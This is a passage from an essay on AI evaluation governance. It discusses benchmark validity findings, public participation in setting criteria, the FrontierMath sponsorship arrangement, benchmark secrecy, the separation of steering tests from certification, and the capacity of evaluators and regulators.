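The people who write the first two steps have most of the power. A company could submit a modest claim that its model easily meets and then advertise a larger one. A sceptic could choose a theory of learning under which no current system could qualify. Kalaitzidis treats disagreement between auditors as a finding in itself, which is reasonable in research, but a regulator eventually has to choose between the auditors' conclusions.

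Few benchmarks would pass the first step easily. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2 per cent defined what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions concerned qualities with no agreed meaning. Only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks therefore had a stated, widely accepted definition. Just 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

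These judgements are rough. Two reviewers each assessed a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was equivalent to giving the same answer to about 76 per cent of yes-or-no questions.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, starting with defining precisely what a benchmark should measure and measuring its parts separately. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose makers say that the difficulty comes from both reading and logic. Bean and colleagues would measure how much each contributes. They would also let the scoring program do the arithmetic, so that a slip in multiplication isn't mistaken for a failure of reasoning. Test-makers who revise an older benchmark should report how results differ between the two versions, which is also the first step towards linking the scores.

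This is good advice about measurement, and it should work well for school mathematics. It can do less for a quality such as harmlessness, because people disagree about what they want. A clear definition helps them see what they disagree about, but if every developer then adopts the first clear definition, the disagreement may go unnoticed. Test-makers would benefit most from that, and more and more of them work in industry. Baack and colleagues found that, for featured benchmarks published in 2025, 49.3 per cent of authors were in industry and 33.0 per cent were in academia.

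### A say for the people affected

Branford and Kraft want regulators to provide places where different groups can debate and challenge decisions about AI systems. They also want each evaluation to be tied to a particular use and setting, and repeated regularly.

They also warn that companies can turn participation into free labour. People who vote on Chatbot Arena help developers improve their products but have no forum for debating what the votes should reward. The organisers have changed the scoring rules several times, and the voters didn't decide those changes. Likewise, developers often test models in less widely spoken languages with translations of English benchmarks, so speakers may be able to correct the wording but have no influence over which questions matter. Denmark's advisory group on school tests had a similarly limited say.

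Participation would amount to renegotiation only if the people affected had some control over the agenda and the result. This need not be expensive. Paying 30 people €200 each a day to meet for ten days would cost €60,000, a small fraction of what Fu and colleagues spent on their coding tasks. It would be harder to find the time and a company or regulator willing to be bound by the outcome.

A sponsor can gain influence well before any panel meets. Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write the problems for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and OpenAI paid for the work. Branford and Kraft report that the two organisations agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, and that OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders couldn't ask about that promise while the arrangement was secret, though this isn't evidence that OpenAI broke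 it. Organised groups could also capture a panel by claiming to speak for users who have never heard of them.

Participation also conflicts with secrecy. People can't debate criteria they haven't seen, but developers can tailor their models to published criteria. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and up to 13 benchmarks. The developers invested in whatever they believed the benchmarks rewarded, while customers' satisfaction depended on the models' true abilities. Hiding the questions and their weighting narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few.

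Dave and colleagues built the market so that benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did, and they offer the result as a hypothesis for others to test. Secrecy plausibly can't make up for criteria that differ from what customers need. A sensible compromise would be to debate the criteria in public, with a few sample questions, and keep the other questions private.

### One test to steer by, another to certify

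In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that people disagree about benchmarks because they use them for two different purposes. A developer improving a model needs a compass, which only has to show whether version B is better than version A. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the model needs a certificate, which has to show that version B makes few enough mistakes. The ImageNet tests were a good compass but a poor certificate, because models scored lower on new images while ranking in nearly the same order.

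Mistakes also harm different people. A misleading compass may waste a developer's training run, whereas a misleading certificate lets an unfit product reach people who had no part in testing it. A company can often try a product on a small scale before adopting it. Koyejo points out that a regulator has less room to experiment and has to deal with developers who optimise for whatever standard it sets.

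Separating steering tests from certificates would ease the tension that Dahler-Larsen identifies. Researchers could revise and dispute their steering tests as often as they liked, because mistakes in them do relatively little harm. A certificate would keep the same criteria for longer, with a formal procedure for changing them, because other people have to rely on it.

The separation would be hard to maintain. Companies have every reason to advertise a good steering score as if it proved that a product was safe. If they needed a certificate to sell a model, they would also be strongly tempted to train the model specifically to pass. Aircraft and medical devices have certificates, but Koyejo concedes that we mostly don't know how to build one for open-ended AI systems in real use.

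The certifier could also come to depend on the companies it certifies. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may take money from developers or sell them other services. Independent evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their own work, covering access to models, payments that depend on the outcome, and withdrawal when they have a conflict of interest.

A public body doesn't need developers as customers, but it does need enough staff. The unit that evaluates models for the Commission has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 36 models passed the threshold, there would be one person per model, even counting staff with other work. A unit of that size would have to rely heavily on tests run by the developers or by firms that also want the developers' business.
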